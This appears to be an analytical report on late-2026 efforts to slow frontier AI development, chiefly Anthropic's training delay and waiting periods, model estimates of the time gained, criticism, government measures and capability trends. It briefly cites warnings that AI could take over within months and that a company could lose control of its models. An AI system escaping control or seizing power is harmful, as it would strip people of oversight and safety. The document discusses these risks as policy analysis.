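The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining will now begin in January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security and safety by then. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models because the programs that detect misuse were not good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though work on safety and security may continue.

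The pause in releases mostly slows adoption, but the other steps can slow development because they affect either the training of the next model or the AI labour available for research.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This may slow capabilities for longer than the delayed training run does, since the first group's moves have no end date. As a rough illustration, if the two groups together made up a tenth of the people who work on capabilities, Anthropic's progress would slow by about 3%, using Cotra's assumption that a 1% change in research labour changes the pace by about 0.3%. But that estimate treats them as average researchers, and the loss of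 senior leaders could matter more.

### How much time the steps would gain

Two estimates suggest that the waiting periods would help, but by much less than Amodei hopes. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He assumes that companies would follow the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, and that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

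| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than a single waiting period because the rule applies to each new model. Research continues during each wait, which limits the delay, because the company can use the best model it has already deployed, and that model is only slightly worse than the new one.

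Postponing one training run has even less effect. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is a little higher. Researchers can still look for better methods and improve existing models during those six weeks, and the eventual training run will benefit from what they find.

These figures are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. The model also assumes that AI will greatly accelerate its own development. If Erdil is right that shortages of chips and data will soon limit self-improvement, denying researchers the newest AI model would slow them less, and the waiting period might delay AI by even less time and would also be less necessary.

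The 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and Anthropic's 14-day version about a tenth. Both are far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Larsen and Dean estimated that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute would cause a delay of about a year. Anthropic's version is closer to a trial run. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the company may lengthen it, and Lifland also sees some value in practising.

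Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, generously in his view, that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it loses control of them, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Even then, the waits would gain only 84 days in total. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, and now thinks Amodei meant 85 km/h.

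He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do, and he supports campaigners who want OpenAI and Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. If governments did nothing in response, rivals would take the place of a company that stopped, and the frontier would slow by no more than the leader's few months of advantage. A company that frightened governments into acting might achieve far more.

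### The criticism of Anthropic

On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers complained that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitment to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered at the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

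Anthropic's defence is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds and others copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, those companies become much more interested in it. He concedes that the approach works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards higher standards, and that the standards are still much too low.

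Rivals seem to copy practices that require only a small sacrifice, such as publishing a safety policy, but so far there is little sign that they will copy a delay. OpenAI's two-week slowdown came before Anthropic's and had a separate cause, and no other leading developer has announced a waiting period.

Some researchers have gone further than Amodei. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, warned in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until safety and security were much better. If Christiano is right, a law that Congress passes in 2027 or a deal that takes two years to negotiate could come too late.

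### What governments have done

The American government has shown that it can stop the use of a frontier model. According to Parekh, in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. This intervention was much faster than those involving nuclear power or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it limited who could use the models, and a company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it to build the next one.

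On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The companies have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

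The commitments are voluntary, and none of the deadlines limits how fast a company may improve its models. If the companies meet them, outsiders will know more about what happens inside the laboratories, which could make a later limit easier to enforce. The first useful evidence will be whether auditors get enough access to find problems, and how companies respond when auditors find one.

The United States and China also agreed during a state visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Scher and colleagues suggested hotlines as a first step towards their treaty, and one could help prevent either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The agreement does not require either country to slow down or let inspectors in.

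In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress.

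The Congress elected in November may be more willing to act. Johnson describes a broad backlash against AI and data centres in those elections, in which Democrats won the House of Representatives. Their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. But a House majority cannot pass a law alone, and many of the voters who disliked data centres were probably thinking about their electricity bills.

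### Whether capabilities have risen more slowly

Scores on Epoch AI's scale show no sign of a slowdown. The best score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024, faster than in the years around the 2023 letter. On November 9, 2026, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gain equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year, and it put the best score above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it by November 17.

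The autumn's steps may still have had an effect, which would appear in 2027. Companies had probably done much of the work on the November models before Amodei called for a slower pace, and the training run that Anthropic postponed was for a later model.

Even then, a slowdown might be too small to notice. If the best score normally rises 14 points a year, a complete halt of six weeks would leave it 1.6 points lower than expected, and a halt of two weeks about half a point lower. One strong release can easily hide a difference of that size. Halving the pace for a whole year would leave the score seven points lower, which would be fairly easy to see. The record can therefore provide evidence against a large slowdown since 2024, but almost none for or against a small one.

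Nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without the letters, pledges and delays, so a steady trend does not rule out that they slowed it. Suppose the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, and automated research would have raised this to 18, but caution kept it at 14. The trend would look unchanged, even though restraint had removed more than a fifth of that year's progress.

This possibility is not very plausible for the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Developers did not report leaving chips idle in response, and they were expanding their computing power about as fast as suppliers allowed. Publicity about dangerous AI may even have attracted investment by persuading people that the technology was powerful. The question is more open for late 2026, because Anthropic has said what it is postponing and when, and AI may be accelerating research at the same time. METR's evaluators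 are inside the company and could compare its progress with what they would have expected, if Anthropic lets them publish enough of the evidence.

### Where caution had a measurable cost

Some decisions to hold back can be measured more directly, because a company gave up a specific ability or a known amount of time. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

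Moonshot acted alone, in a country whose government has not agreed to any slowdown, and accepted a worse result on a test that competitors can see. This restraint was real but narrow. The new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and by early December it led all models with downloadable weights on one independent measure of general progress. Removing a dangerous skill did not noticeably slow Moonshot's advance.

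Anthropic made a larger commercial sacrifice earlier in the year. By March, its Mythos model had turned out to have hacking abilities comparable to those of a nation state, and in April the company began a project to help defenders prepare. Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model of that class, came out in June. Customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, while Anthropic's own researchers could keep learning from Mythos.

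Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning Amodei announced the November delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had sold its shares at $83, and they had fallen below that price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, especially since rumours of a major breakthrough at the company had circulated over the weekend. Still, a chief executive who blames shareholders for the speed of development would have expected the price to fall.
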